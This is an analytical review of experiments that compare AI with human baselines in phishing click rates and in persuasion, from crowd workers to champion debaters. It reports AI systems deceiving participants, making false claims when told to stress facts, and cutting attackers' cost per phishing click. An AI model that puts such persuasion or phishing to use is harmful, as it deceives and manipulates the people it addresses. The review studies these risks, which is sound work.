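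Participants had supplied these details themselves, so the AI started from accurate information. Even so, people became suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague, or when the request would not normally have come by email. The Braunschweig profiles came from web searches and sometimes mixed up people with similar names, so longer profiles may have contained more mistakes. Francia and colleagues asked people who knew the emails were fake what they would do. They had no human-written baseline, so their results can't show whether a person would have used the same details better.

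### Clicks per hour and clicks per dollar

The click rate is the right measure if the attacker has only a few valuable targets. An attacker with thousands of possible targets cares more about the cost of each click, and this gives a second baseline:

cost per click = cost per email ÷ click rate

The specialist needed 11 hours and 40 minutes for 100 emails and got 24 clicks, or about 29 minutes of skilled work per click. The AI emails cost about $0.03 each, or roughly 30 cents per click. To match that cost per click, the specialist would have to be paid about 62 cents an hour.

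Most of the $0.03 is an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for a graphics processor. The paper's introduction gives a higher total of $150 for 3,310 emails, which would raise the cost per click to about $0.45. At either price, the AI emails are far cheaper than skilled labor once the system has been built.

The difference in speed is smaller than the difference in cost. The system needed about 45 seconds per email on a single processor, which Czybik and colleagues describe as nearly nine times faster than the specialist. But its emails each got fewer than half as many clicks as the specialist's, so it got just under four times as many clicks per hour. An attacker could increase that advantage by renting more processors, which would be easier than finding more phishing specialists.

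These figures leave out the time it took to build the system. The Harvard team estimated 260 hours for theirs. If this one took as long, each of its 330 clicks took about 47 minutes of human work, compared with 29 for the specialist, and the AI would need to send about 5,400 emails before it saved any labor. This is only an illustration, because the 260 hours are for a different system, but it shows that the advantage depends on the attacker using the system more than once. The researchers also read every email before sending it, for ethical reasons, which an attacker could skip.

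Generic email is cheaper still, so an attacker with an unlimited supply of addresses might do best to send more of it. Tailoring pays when the supply is limited, as it is when the target is one particular university. The relevant figure is then the cost of each additional click:

cost per extra click = extra cost per email ÷ (tailored click rate − generic click rate)

Each extra click costs about 66 cents ($0.03 ÷ 0.045) with the AI and takes the specialist about 38 minutes of work. Among people with long profiles, each extra click from the AI would cost about $3.50, if the AI produced any extra clicks there.

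Suppose an attacker wrote to all 4,010 people with public profiles. At the click rates per email sent, generic emails would get about 210 clicks, AI emails about 400 and the specialist's emails about 960. The specialist would need 468 hours, or almost 12 working weeks, and few attackers would spend that long on ordinary employees. The realistic alternative to an AI email is therefore a generic one for most staff, and AI adds to their risk. Replacing the specialist with these models would reduce the risk to the few people a specialist would already target. An organization that faces both kinds of attack needs a weighted baseline, which a later section calculates.

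### Larger experiments with other baselines

In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) sent test emails to 9,129 employees of a large American university. Lateral phishing comes from a compromised account inside the organization, so people tend to trust it. The human baseline was a skilled writer, a communications professional who received the same instructions as GPT-4 for three emails. The instructions called for generic text with some urgency, so the emails weren't tailored to individuals.

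| Topic | Click rate, human | Click rate, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Request from the recipient's supervisor | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| Glasses for a solar eclipse | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| Offer of a remote job | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| All three | 10.9% | 12.2% |

GPT-4 was ahead by 1.2 points overall, with a confidence interval from about −0.1 to 2.5. Bethany and colleagues mark this difference as statistically significant, but their test statistic of 1.84 is below the usual two-sided threshold of 1.96. The result is much more precise than the tie in the Harvard experiment.

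That precision applies only to these six emails. Each writer produced one email per topic, and nearly all of GPT-4's lead came from the eclipse email. A different professional, or a second attempt by GPT-4, might have reversed that lead. The topic affected the click rate far more than the writer did, with about 21% of people clicking on the supervisor's request and fewer than 5% on the job offer.

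The researchers also edited the human texts to bring them closer to GPT-4's in subject, sender, urgency and degree of personalization. This makes it easier to attribute any remaining difference to the writing, but it removes other decisions that a skilled human might have made better or worse than GPT-4. A communications professional is not necessarily good at deception, either. The experiment is evidence that GPT-4 could write one phishing email for many recipients about as well as this professional, given the same brief. It doesn't contradict the result from Braunschweig, where the specialist decided what to say to each person.

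In 2024, Weinz and colleagues ran an experiment at three companies in Central Europe with a different kind of baseline, an email of their own that told recipients their account was blocked until they set up an extra login step. ChatGPT wrote one email for each company, inviting staff to take part in a survey. These emails were based on public information about the company rather than about individual employees. The click rates count only people who opened the email.

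At the medium-sized company, 31.5% of those who opened the AI email followed the link, compared with 3.9% for the researchers' email. At the largest company, which had more than 30,000 employees, the rates were 4.5% for the AI email and 8.1% for the researchers' email. The uplift from AI was therefore about 28 percentage points at the medium-sized company and −4 at the largest. The smallest company received too few emails to add much evidence. Czybik and colleagues cite this experiment for its click rates above 30%, but the researchers' email did better at the largest company, which supplied most of the data.

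Part of the difference may come from the baseline. Employees of the medium-sized company already used the extra login step, so a request to set it up made little sense to them, and few clicked. Weinz and colleagues chose not to compare the AI email statistically with their own, because the two differed in too many ways. To measure the AI's contribution, they would have needed a survey invitation written by a person from the same information.

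## Persuasion trials that used crowd workers, online commenters and consultants

While phishing researchers count clicks, persuasion researchers usually measure how much people's opinions change after reading a message or having a conversation. Their human baselines have ranged from survey-takers with only a few minutes for the task to professional political consultants.

### Crowd workers who wrote messages

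*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in late 2022 with 4,829 Americans. The AI messages came from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old.

Two of the experiments had a human baseline, written by crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) who already supported the policy they wrote about. They wrote 50 messages for a public smoking ban and 50 for an assault weapons ban. The researchers gave them the same instructions as the AI and promised a $100 bonus for the most persuasive message. Each participant read one randomly chosen message and rated the policy from 0 to 100. A control group read a neutral text, such as a history of skiing.

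| Shift in support, compared with the neutral text | Smoking ban | Assault weapons ban |
|---|---|---|
| AI message | +3.6 | +1.8 |
| Crowd worker's message | +3.4 | +2.4 |
| AI message that a person picked from five | +5.0 | +2.4 |

The AI's uplift was therefore two to four points against the neutral text and about zero against the crowd workers. For the smoking ban, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between AI and crowd workers runs from −1.6 to +2.1 points. The messages moved opinion by only three or four points in total, so the data are compatible with an AI half as persuasive as the crowd workers or more than one and a half times as persuasive.

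The last row of the table covers AI messages chosen by 600 other participants, 300 for each policy. Each participant read five AI messages and picked the one they thought most persuasive. Across both experiments, the chosen messages did 0.9 points better than unselected AI messages, with an interval that just includes zero. Nobody selected the human messages this way, so the first row is the fair comparison with the crowd workers.

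Robb Willer, one of the researchers, says in Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* that shifts this small would not "destabilize society". That conclusion depends on the comparison with the neutral text. The tie with crowd workers is more relevant to a campaign short of writers and wondering whether AI could fill in for volunteers. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that professionals might have written better messages.

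### Strangers in a live debate

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, replaced the single message with a live text debate. They recruited 900 people in the US for 600 debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They randomly assigned each participant a side to argue and an opponent, either GPT-4 or another participant. In half the debates, the opponent received personal data about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the ten-minute debate.

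In Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), the human baseline was a stranger who had learned the topic and the side to defend only minutes earlier, and who might not have believed the position. The working paper says participants received a flat £2.50 for about 16 minutes, and it mentions no bonus for persuading anyone.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of higher agreement, compared with a human without personal data | 95% confidence interval |
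|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| Human with personal data | −16% | −42% to +23% |

The 81% is a rise in odds, not in probability. Odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 40% of people who debate a human end up agreeing with their opponent, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Raising them by 81% gives 1.21, which corresponds to a chance of about 55%, so the uplift in this example is 15 percentage points.

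The paper's other headline figure, 64.4%, is the same result in another form:

1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) ≈ 0.644

The trial's 64.4% figure compares pairs of participants, one who debated GPT-4 with personal data and one who debated a human. GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4% of the pairs, excluding ties, where the two opponents were equally persuasive. Ties can be common on a five-point scale. If 40% of pairs were ties, GPT-4 would win about 39% of all comparisons and lose 21%. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* (2026) reports that GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, without mentioning that the figure excludes ties.

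The human opponents were also a weak baseline, because participants who debated them tended to move away from the opponent's position and towards the one they had been defending. The same happened in every other condition except GPT-4 with personal data. Arguing for a position for ten minutes may be enough to make people like it more. Both humans and AI might have found it easier to persuade someone who only had to listen.

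The original article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal data than without. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (September 2026) because of a calculation error. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, not 4%, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. The experiment still shows that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than these strangers, but it doesn't establish that the personal data was the reason.

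### Persuaders who earned a bonus for success

If the humans in a study have no reason to try hard, the AI will look better than it should. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, set out to fix this. (Some readers will know the study as "Schoenegger et al.", after the first author of an earlier version.)

In February 2025, 888 Americans took a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. 180 took it alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, persuaders were randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Everyone received £5, and the 50 most persuasive of the 354 human persuaders earned another £10. The most accurate quiz takers earned the same bonus, which gave all quiz takers a reason to resist bad advice.

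| Outcome | Alone | Human persuader | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that followed the persuader | – | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right one | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong one | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

Quiz takers followed Claude 7.6 percentage points more often than the humans, with a confidence interval from 4.7 to 10.6. The last row is more informative about deception, because people who take the quiz alone already get about 30% of the answers wrong. When Claude tried to mislead quiz takers, their accuracy was 15 points lower than with no persuader and 7 points lower than with a human trying to mislead them.

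Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question of the quiz and shrank by about one point with each further question, while the humans' success rate stayed level. A study with a single question would therefore have found a much larger lead. The lead shrank mainly when Claude argued for wrong answers, and people who confidently rejected one of its false claims followed it less afterwards. A scammer who needs to deceive someone only once might therefore benefit more from the large early lead than a propagandist who wants a regular audience.

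The follow-up experiment with DeepSeek v3 is weaker evidence because it had no human persuaders. Liu and colleagues instead compared the model with the humans from the first experiment, using only the question types that appeared in both experiments. DeepSeek's overall lead of 3 points could be due to chance, though the model misled people more often than the humans had.

### What a bonus can and cannot buy

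The bonuses in these studies were small. Liu and colleagues shared £500 among 354 persuaders, an average of £1.41 each. Bai and colleagues offered a $100 prize, which comes to $2 per message. Both bonuses were also contest prizes, which give people little reason to try if they think they won't win. Paying for each person persuaded would reward effort from everyone.

Neither team included a group of humans who did the same task without a bonus. Their results therefore can't show how much the bonus improved human performance, or whether a larger one would have let humans match Claude.

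Higher pay also increases effort more easily than skill. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders wrote about 14, in chats that lasted no more than three minutes. A bigger bonus might have raised the human figure to 20, but probably not to 70. Salvi and colleagues restricted GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and the humans in that study wrote more than it did. Limits on length affect the comparison as much as pay does, and researchers have to decide whether an AI's speed is part of what they want to measure.

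How persuaders should be paid depends on whom the AI would replace. Flat pay is reasonable if the question is whether a chatbot argues better than an ordinary person online. A salesperson on commission or a fraudster earns money only by succeeding, and has usually had months of practice. To represent them, researchers would need to pay for results and either recruit experienced people or give novices time to learn. The persuaders described as "incentivized humans" did have a motive to succeed, but they were crowd workers doing an unfamiliar task for half an hour.

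### Political consultants, all from one party

Political consultants should be a stronger baseline, since persuasion is their job. For *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025), Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues recruited eight consultants from US firms and gave them much the same instructions as Bai and colleagues gave their crowd workers. The consultants wrote 18 messages of under 200 words, three for and three against each of three claims. In late 2023, the researchers tested these messages and GPT-4's on 4,955 Republicans and Democrats. A control group saw no message.

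GPT-4 wrote some messages plainly and others in the role of a partisan Democrat or Republican. Role-playing made no significant difference overall, although the researchers had expected people to find a message more convincing if it sounded like their own party. The more striking result was GPT-4's lead over the consultants, shown here in points on a 100-point scale. The role-playing column includes only readers whose party matched the role.

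| Position argued | GPT-4 in role | GPT-4 without a role |
|---|---|---|
| US elections are rigged | +6.7 | +4.1 |
| Deportations are a good solution | +4.9 | +3.4 |
| Vaccine mandates are a bad response | +5.9 | +6.3 |
| US elections are not rigged | −1.6 | +0.9 |
| Deportations are not a good solution | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | +1.2 | +1.5 |

The first three positions are more common on the American right and the last three on the left. The role-playing GPT-4 beat the consultants by an average of 5.8 points on the right-leaning positions. It trailed them by half a point on the left-leaning ones, where none of the individual differences was statistically significant.

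All eight consultants were Democrats, because the researchers had trouble recruiting conservatives. Half of the human baseline therefore consists of people arguing against their own side, whereas Bai and colleagues accepted only writers who supported the policy. A campaign would normally hire consultants who share its politics, so the last three rows are the better guide to whether GPT-4 could replace them, and they show rough parity.

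Hackenburg and colleagues considered whether the consultants had put less effort into the right-leaning messages, but found that these were about as long as the others. Length is only a rough measure of effort, and the researchers do not report the consultants' pay. They also note that consultants often work in teams for weeks and may be more used to writing slogans or speeches than messages of 8 to 12 sentences. There were only three messages for each position, so one poor message could considerably lower the human average. The study is good evidence that GPT-4 could match a consultant's quick draft in 2023, but it did not test a professional campaign.

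### Experienced debaters and a different outcome

In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) matched Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, against 20 experienced debaters in 100 debates. Each debate had six turns and followed the Oxford style, in which one side defends a motion and the other opposes it. Five people judged an anonymized copy of each debate, choosing a winner and scoring both sides on qualities such as clarity and evidence.

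The model's win rate was 51.2%. This presumably means that it won 256 of the 500 individual verdicts, because 100 debates with a single winner each would give a whole-number percentage. The margin of error would be about 4 points if the verdicts were independent. But five raters judged each debate, so the margin is probably larger, and it could approach 10 points if those five mostly agreed with one another.

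The model had a higher average score than 15 of the human debaters and a lower one than the other five. It would have looked inferior if the researchers had recruited only those five, which shows how much a baseline of "experts" depends on which experts they recruit.

The main outcome was how well spectators thought each side argued, so these numbers don't measure uplift in persuasion. A debater can win on clarity without changing anyone's mind. Llama generally scored higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on how convincing it was. Belluzzo and colleagues also asked raters for their own views before and after. These tended to shift towards the side the rater had picked as the winner, whether human or model. This suggests a link between judged quality and persuasion, but raters may also have favored the side that was already persuading them.

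### Reddit commenters who never joined a study

The largest claimed AI advantage comes from a University of Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. A poster who changes their mind awards the commenter a "delta". *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports that AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments (9% to 18% of the time, depending on the version, compared with about 3%).

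The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three versions of the AI, but did not randomize whether an AI or a human replied. The humans were ordinary users who chose which posts to answer and how much care to take. For the AI, the researchers excluded posts that required recent knowledge, then had the models write 16 drafts per post and published the one that another model ranked highest. They also dropped more than half of the 1,061 posts from the analysis because the posts were later deleted. The ratio therefore combines the effects of the AI's writing, the choice of posts and the selection of drafts. To isolate the AI's contribution, the researchers would have needed to assign some posts to human writers at random.

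The experiment also had a serious ethical problem. The researchers were trying to persuade people who hadn't agreed to take part, and they planned to tell the forum only afterwards.

### No message, a neutral text, a static message or a conversation

Persuasion studies also differ in their control groups. The control group for the consultants' messages saw nothing, while the one in the experiments by Bai and colleagues read a neutral text on an irrelevant topic. The neutral text is the more careful choice because it is an active control.

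The choice of control group doesn't affect the gap between AI and humans if both are compared with the same one. In the smoking-ban experiment, a control group with half a point more support would have lowered the AI's effect from 3.6 to 3.1 and the crowd workers' from 3.4 to 2.9, so the gap would still have been 0.2 points. When a study has no human persuaders, however, the result depends entirely on the control group.

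A static persuasive message is a much more demanding baseline for a chatbot. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used one in a set of experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Some participants read a 200-word message written by an AI, and others discussed the issue with the same model. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

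| Model | Effect of a static message | Effect of a conversation | Gain from conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 pp | 9.0 pp | +2.9 pp |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 pp | 10.5 pp | +3.6 pp |

GPT-4o's conversation thus has an uplift of 9 points against the control group and 3 points against its own static message. The gain is about half of the static effect for both models. (The paper gives 41% for GPT-4o, but its own figures of 2.94 and 6.1 work out at 48%.)

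Part of the gain may come from more material. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while most people can read 200 words in about a minute. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that models tended to be more persuasive when they made more factual claims, with each extra claim corresponding to about 0.3 points. Comparing the conversation with a static text that makes as many claims would help separate the effect of interaction from that of information.

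In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found instead that neither interactive AI messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. An advantage of three points is easy to miss without a very large sample, so the two results may be compatible. The experiments also used different issues and kinds of interaction, and conversation may help more in some settings than in others.

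In the UK experiments, giving the AI personal data across several methods added only about 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. If the same is true of the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, the personal data probably contributed little to GPT-4's lead over the human opponents.

A tie with crowd workers in 2022, or with consultants in 2023, is a poor guide to how today's models compare with people, because the models have changed a great deal since then. Even two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, had different effects in the UK experiments, at 8.6 and 11.8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would reach about 16. Comparing these numbers with the 2 to 4 points for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 wouldn't give a rate of progress, since the issues, countries and control groups were different.

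Hackenburg and colleagues inferred from the link between information and persuasion that AI could surpass even elite human persuaders, because it can produce many facts quickly. Their experiments had no human persuaders, so this remained a prediction until a 2026 study compared AI with several kinds of human persuader, including experts.

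## AI against five classes of human persuader

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026, revised November 2026) tested that prediction in four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. The human persuaders ranged from crowd workers to world champion debaters, so readers can see how the AI's lead changes as the baseline gets stronger.

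Three of the experiments measured attitudes. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy, had a text conversation with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. Software randomly matched them with an AI or a human, and nobody told them which. The AIs were six models from four companies, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers told the models to rely on facts and evidence, the strategy that had worked best in the earlier UK experiments.

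The researchers measured every persuader's effect against an active control, in which participants chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic.

### How the researchers recruited, paid and prepared the humans

| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Advance notice | Paid preparation | Practice conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | None | None |
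| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 4 days | None | 13 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days | None | None |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days | 8 hours | 5 |
| Coached debaters | 43 | £30 | 6 weeks | 16 hours | 25 |

The random laypeople were crowd workers, much like the human persuaders in earlier studies. The selected laypeople came from a tournament in which 1,154 crowd workers competed over four rounds and three weeks. The most persuasive people advanced in each round, and the researchers invited roughly the top tenth to take part in the main study.

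The canvassers worked for a British fundraising company and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The elite debaters chose the ten policy positions they expected to argue most persuasively, and everyone else had to use the same ones. Forty-three of the 56 elite debaters returned for a second experiment after extra training, as the coached debaters. Their figures in the table include their work from the first experiment.

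The rewards for success were much larger than in the earlier studies. In every class except the random laypeople, the best persuader won £1,000 and the next three won £750, £500 and £250. The selected laypeople and the debaters also earned up to about £15 per conversation, depending on how persuasive they were compared with the AI, and averaged £8 to £10. As in the earlier studies, no group did the same task without a bonus.

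### The lead shrinks as the baseline gets stronger

The table shows how much each class changed people's minds compared with the neutral chat, and how much more the AI changed them. The ratio in the last column is the AI's effect divided by the human effect.

| Persuaders | Effect against the neutral chat | AI's lead | 95% confidence interval for the lead | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp | 6.7 to 9.7 | 2.7 |
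| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp | 4.3 to 7.5 | 1.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp | 4.1 to 7.1 | 1.8 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp | 3.1 to 6.1 | 1.6 |
| Coached debaters | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp | 2.5 to 5.7 | 1.4 |

AI was almost three times as persuasive as crowd workers with no preparation, and about 40% more persuasive than champion debaters who had trained against it. A journalist could accurately report either figure as AI's advantage over people. The lead halves from the top row to the bottom one, but every interval is well above zero. Unlike in the phishing experiments, a stronger human baseline did not turn the AI's advantage into a tie or a deficit.

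The numbers also follow the formula in the first section almost exactly. Elite debaters were 3.6 points more persuasive than random laypeople, and the AI's lead over them was 3.6 points smaller. The bottom row doesn't fit because Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the AI's lead over the coached debaters from its results in the second experiment alone. With the AI effect of 12.9 points implied by the row above, that lead would be 3.2 points and the ratio 1.3.

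Unlike the leads, the ratios depend on the control group. If a different control group made every persuader's effect one point higher, the ratio for the random laypeople would fall from 2.7 to 2.4.

### "Expert" is not one level

The canvassers persuade people for a living, yet they did no better than the selected laypeople. The difference of 0.3 points is too small to be meaningful, and the two classes took part in different experiments. Canvassers and elite debaters could both be called "human experts", but a study with only canvassers would have found an AI lead of about 6 points, and one with only elite debaters a lead of about 4.6.

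One likely reason is that the canvassers' experience was in a different task. They usually talk to people in person about charities, but in the study they typed arguments about policy. They also had no practice conversations, while the selected laypeople had already had 13. The tournament selected people for success at the study's own task, which may matter more than professional experience with a similar task.

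For the same reason, the 2.5-point gap between the random and the selected laypeople isn't purely a difference in talent. The selected group had also practiced, knew about the task in advance and earned more.

Averages could hide a few people who were as good as the AI, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each persuader's effect separately, counting the coached debaters once before and once after their training. None of the 318 estimates reached the AI's average of 13.9 points in the first two experiments. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater.

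The individual estimates are limited evidence that no human can out-persuade the AI, because each elite debater had only about 18 conversations and each random layperson about eight, too few to measure one person's ability well. The statistical method allows for this by pulling each estimate towards the average for the class, which also makes a true outlier harder to detect. When the researchers repeated the analysis without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. Chance alone would produce about 16 if every human were exactly as persuasive as the AI, so the data give no sign of a human who could beat it, though they can't rule out that one exists.

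The AI's lead also depended on the audience. It was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. People who already agree have less room to move, so the effects of different persuaders can't differ as much. A study with the same AI and human persuaders would therefore have found a smaller lead if it had recruited mostly sympathetic participants.

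### Eight hours of training against the AI

Board game players have improved by studying AI that could beat them, so Hackenburg and colleagues gave the returning debaters a similar opportunity. In two four-hour sessions, the debaters could practice against the AI and read its instructions. They could also see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and what the AI would have written instead at any point in those conversations.

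After the training, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. But their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to +2.5, so the training may not have made them more persuasive.

In the analysis that uses the AI's results from each experiment separately, its lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after. (The table gives 4.6 rather than 6.0 because it uses a pooled estimate of the AI's effect.) The debaters' improvement accounts for only about half of this drop. The rest presumably reflects a slightly lower AI score in the second experiment, which is unrelated to coaching.

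The study had no comparison group of debaters who came back without coaching, so even the one-point gain could be due to practice, or to the better debaters being keener to return. Still, the debaters had spent an average of nine years learning to argue, and a day with the AI's methods didn't bring them close to matching the AI. Its most obvious advantage was how much it wrote, and they couldn't copy that.

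### Slowing the AI down

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds. Coaching did not reduce this difference in throughput, the amount of text a persuader produces in a given time. Coached debaters wrote 59 words per message but took 110 seconds, so they wrote slightly fewer words per minute.

To find out how much throughput mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a constrained AI to the second experiment. It waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote messages of about the same length as a debater's. The delay was easy to program, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore set a new target for each model every day:

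new target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already completed. If a model had averaged 60 words halfway through and E was 51, the next target would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5, or 42 words. This procedure matches the average length but not the length of each message, so some replies were still longer than a person would have written. The constrained AI averaged 55 words per message.

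| Persuader in the second experiment | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Gap to the unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 pp |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 pp |

The constrained AI tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). This tie is far more informative than the one in the Harvard phishing experiment because the interval rules out a large advantage for either side.

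The constrained AI tied with the coached debaters, the strongest humans in the study. Its effect against the neutral chat must therefore have been close to their 9.7 points, about twice that of the random laypeople. Even when slowed down, the AI was probably well ahead of an ordinary person, though the comparison is rough because no experiment included both the constrained AI and the laypeople.

The constraint made the AI's messages both shorter and slower to arrive, so the experiment can't show which change mattered more. Testing one AI that wrote short messages instantly and another that wrote long ones slowly would have separated the two effects.

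### Arguing under equal conditions, or as people would meet the AI

The study found that AI was about 4 points more persuasive than the best humans it tested, but not when message length and speed were equal. Which result is relevant depends on the question being asked.

The constrained comparison, which gives the AI and the human the same number of words and the same time, is the right one for judging how well the AI argues. In this comparison, the AI matches a champion debater. The result is useful to researchers who want to understand where the AI's advantage comes from, or to predict whether it would persist under strict limits, such as those of a formal debate.

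The unconstrained comparison is the right one for estimating what happens when someone uses the AI. A campaign that replaces its text canvassers with a chatbot has no reason to make the chatbot wait a minute and a half before each reply, and neither does a scammer. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organization Forethought, describes the constraint as a handicap, which is fair for this purpose because speed is part of what the AI offers its users.

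Tappin, one of the study's authors, argues more generally in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that anyone who wants to know how chatbots affect society should compare them with what people would otherwise have done. By that standard the coached debaters are an odd baseline too, because hardly any voter would otherwise have spent 14 minutes with a champion debater. The alternative might be an advertisement, a canvasser or nothing.

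The unconstrained comparison also wasn't entirely realistic for the humans. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep them from using AI, and didn't let them type while waiting for a reply. They acknowledge that this may have slowed people down. A professional who answers the same objections every day could keep a file of well-researched paragraphs and paste in the right one within seconds. Since throughput made so much difference to the AI, increasing it might have helped the debaters too.

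The 4-point lead is a good estimate of an unrestricted AI's advantage over skilled people who must compose every message on the spot. The advantage could be smaller against skilled people with prepared text. The experiment has no result for people who can also consult an AI.

### How much the number of claims explains

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI is more persuasive because it makes more factual claims per conversation. They used an automated system to count checkable claims. The unconstrained AI made about 37 per conversation and the constrained AI about 12. The percentage increase after coaching implies that the debaters made only about 3 before it and 4 or 5 afterwards.

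Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Participants' ratings are consistent with this. When the researchers constrained the AI, ratings for the strength of its arguments and for how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, while ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7.

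This is good evidence that information is part of the explanation, but the 89% should be read with caution. It describes averages for 13 groups, which are less noisy than thousands of individual conversations. Nobody randomly assigned the number of claims, and groups that made more of them also differed in other ways, such as how much they wrote. In the earlier UK experiments, information density explained 44% of the differences in persuasiveness between models, according to The Decoder.

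The tie is also hard to explain by the number of claims alone. Cutting the AI's claims from 37 to 12 made it about 4 points less persuasive. The coached debaters made only 4 or 5 claims, which is nearly as large a proportional drop from 12, yet they were as persuasive as the constrained AI. They must have done something else well or chosen better claims. The researchers' model provides weak evidence for this. With the constrained AI included, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI for the same number of claims, although the confidence interval just includes zero.

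In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the others, and the AI outperformed them by 6 points.

The claims didn't have to be true to be persuasive. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well than the total number of claims, and the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with participants' sense that the persuader had made things up. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that in the earlier UK experiments, telling GPT-4o to concentrate on facts reduced its accuracy from about 80% to 60%. A human campaigner who cares about being caught in a falsehood can't make claims at that rate, so the human and the AI may also differ in how much honesty constrains them.

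### Real money for Save the Children

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, used AI to persuade people to sign real petitions, and found that the versions that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Telling the AI to supply information about the issue worked well for changing opinions but produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies in their second experiment. AI's lead over human persuaders in trials that measure opinions on a 100-point scale might therefore disappear when the outcome is an action.

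The fourth experiment in the study of human persuaders measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could give any part of it to Save the Children. The persuader was either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023. The researchers told Claude to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve.

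| Persuader | Extra donation, compared with the neutral chat | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.3 pp (about 21p) | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.6 pp (about 7p) | 1.5 to 11.6 |

Claude's lead was 14.7 percentage points of the bonus, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1, so it almost certainly raised more. The abstract calls it "nearly 3x more effective", and the effects in the table give a ratio of 3.2. But this ratio also has a small and uncertain denominator, the canvassers' effect. If the gap stayed the same, the ratio would be about 11 with the canvassers' true effect at the bottom of its interval and about 2.3 with it at the top.

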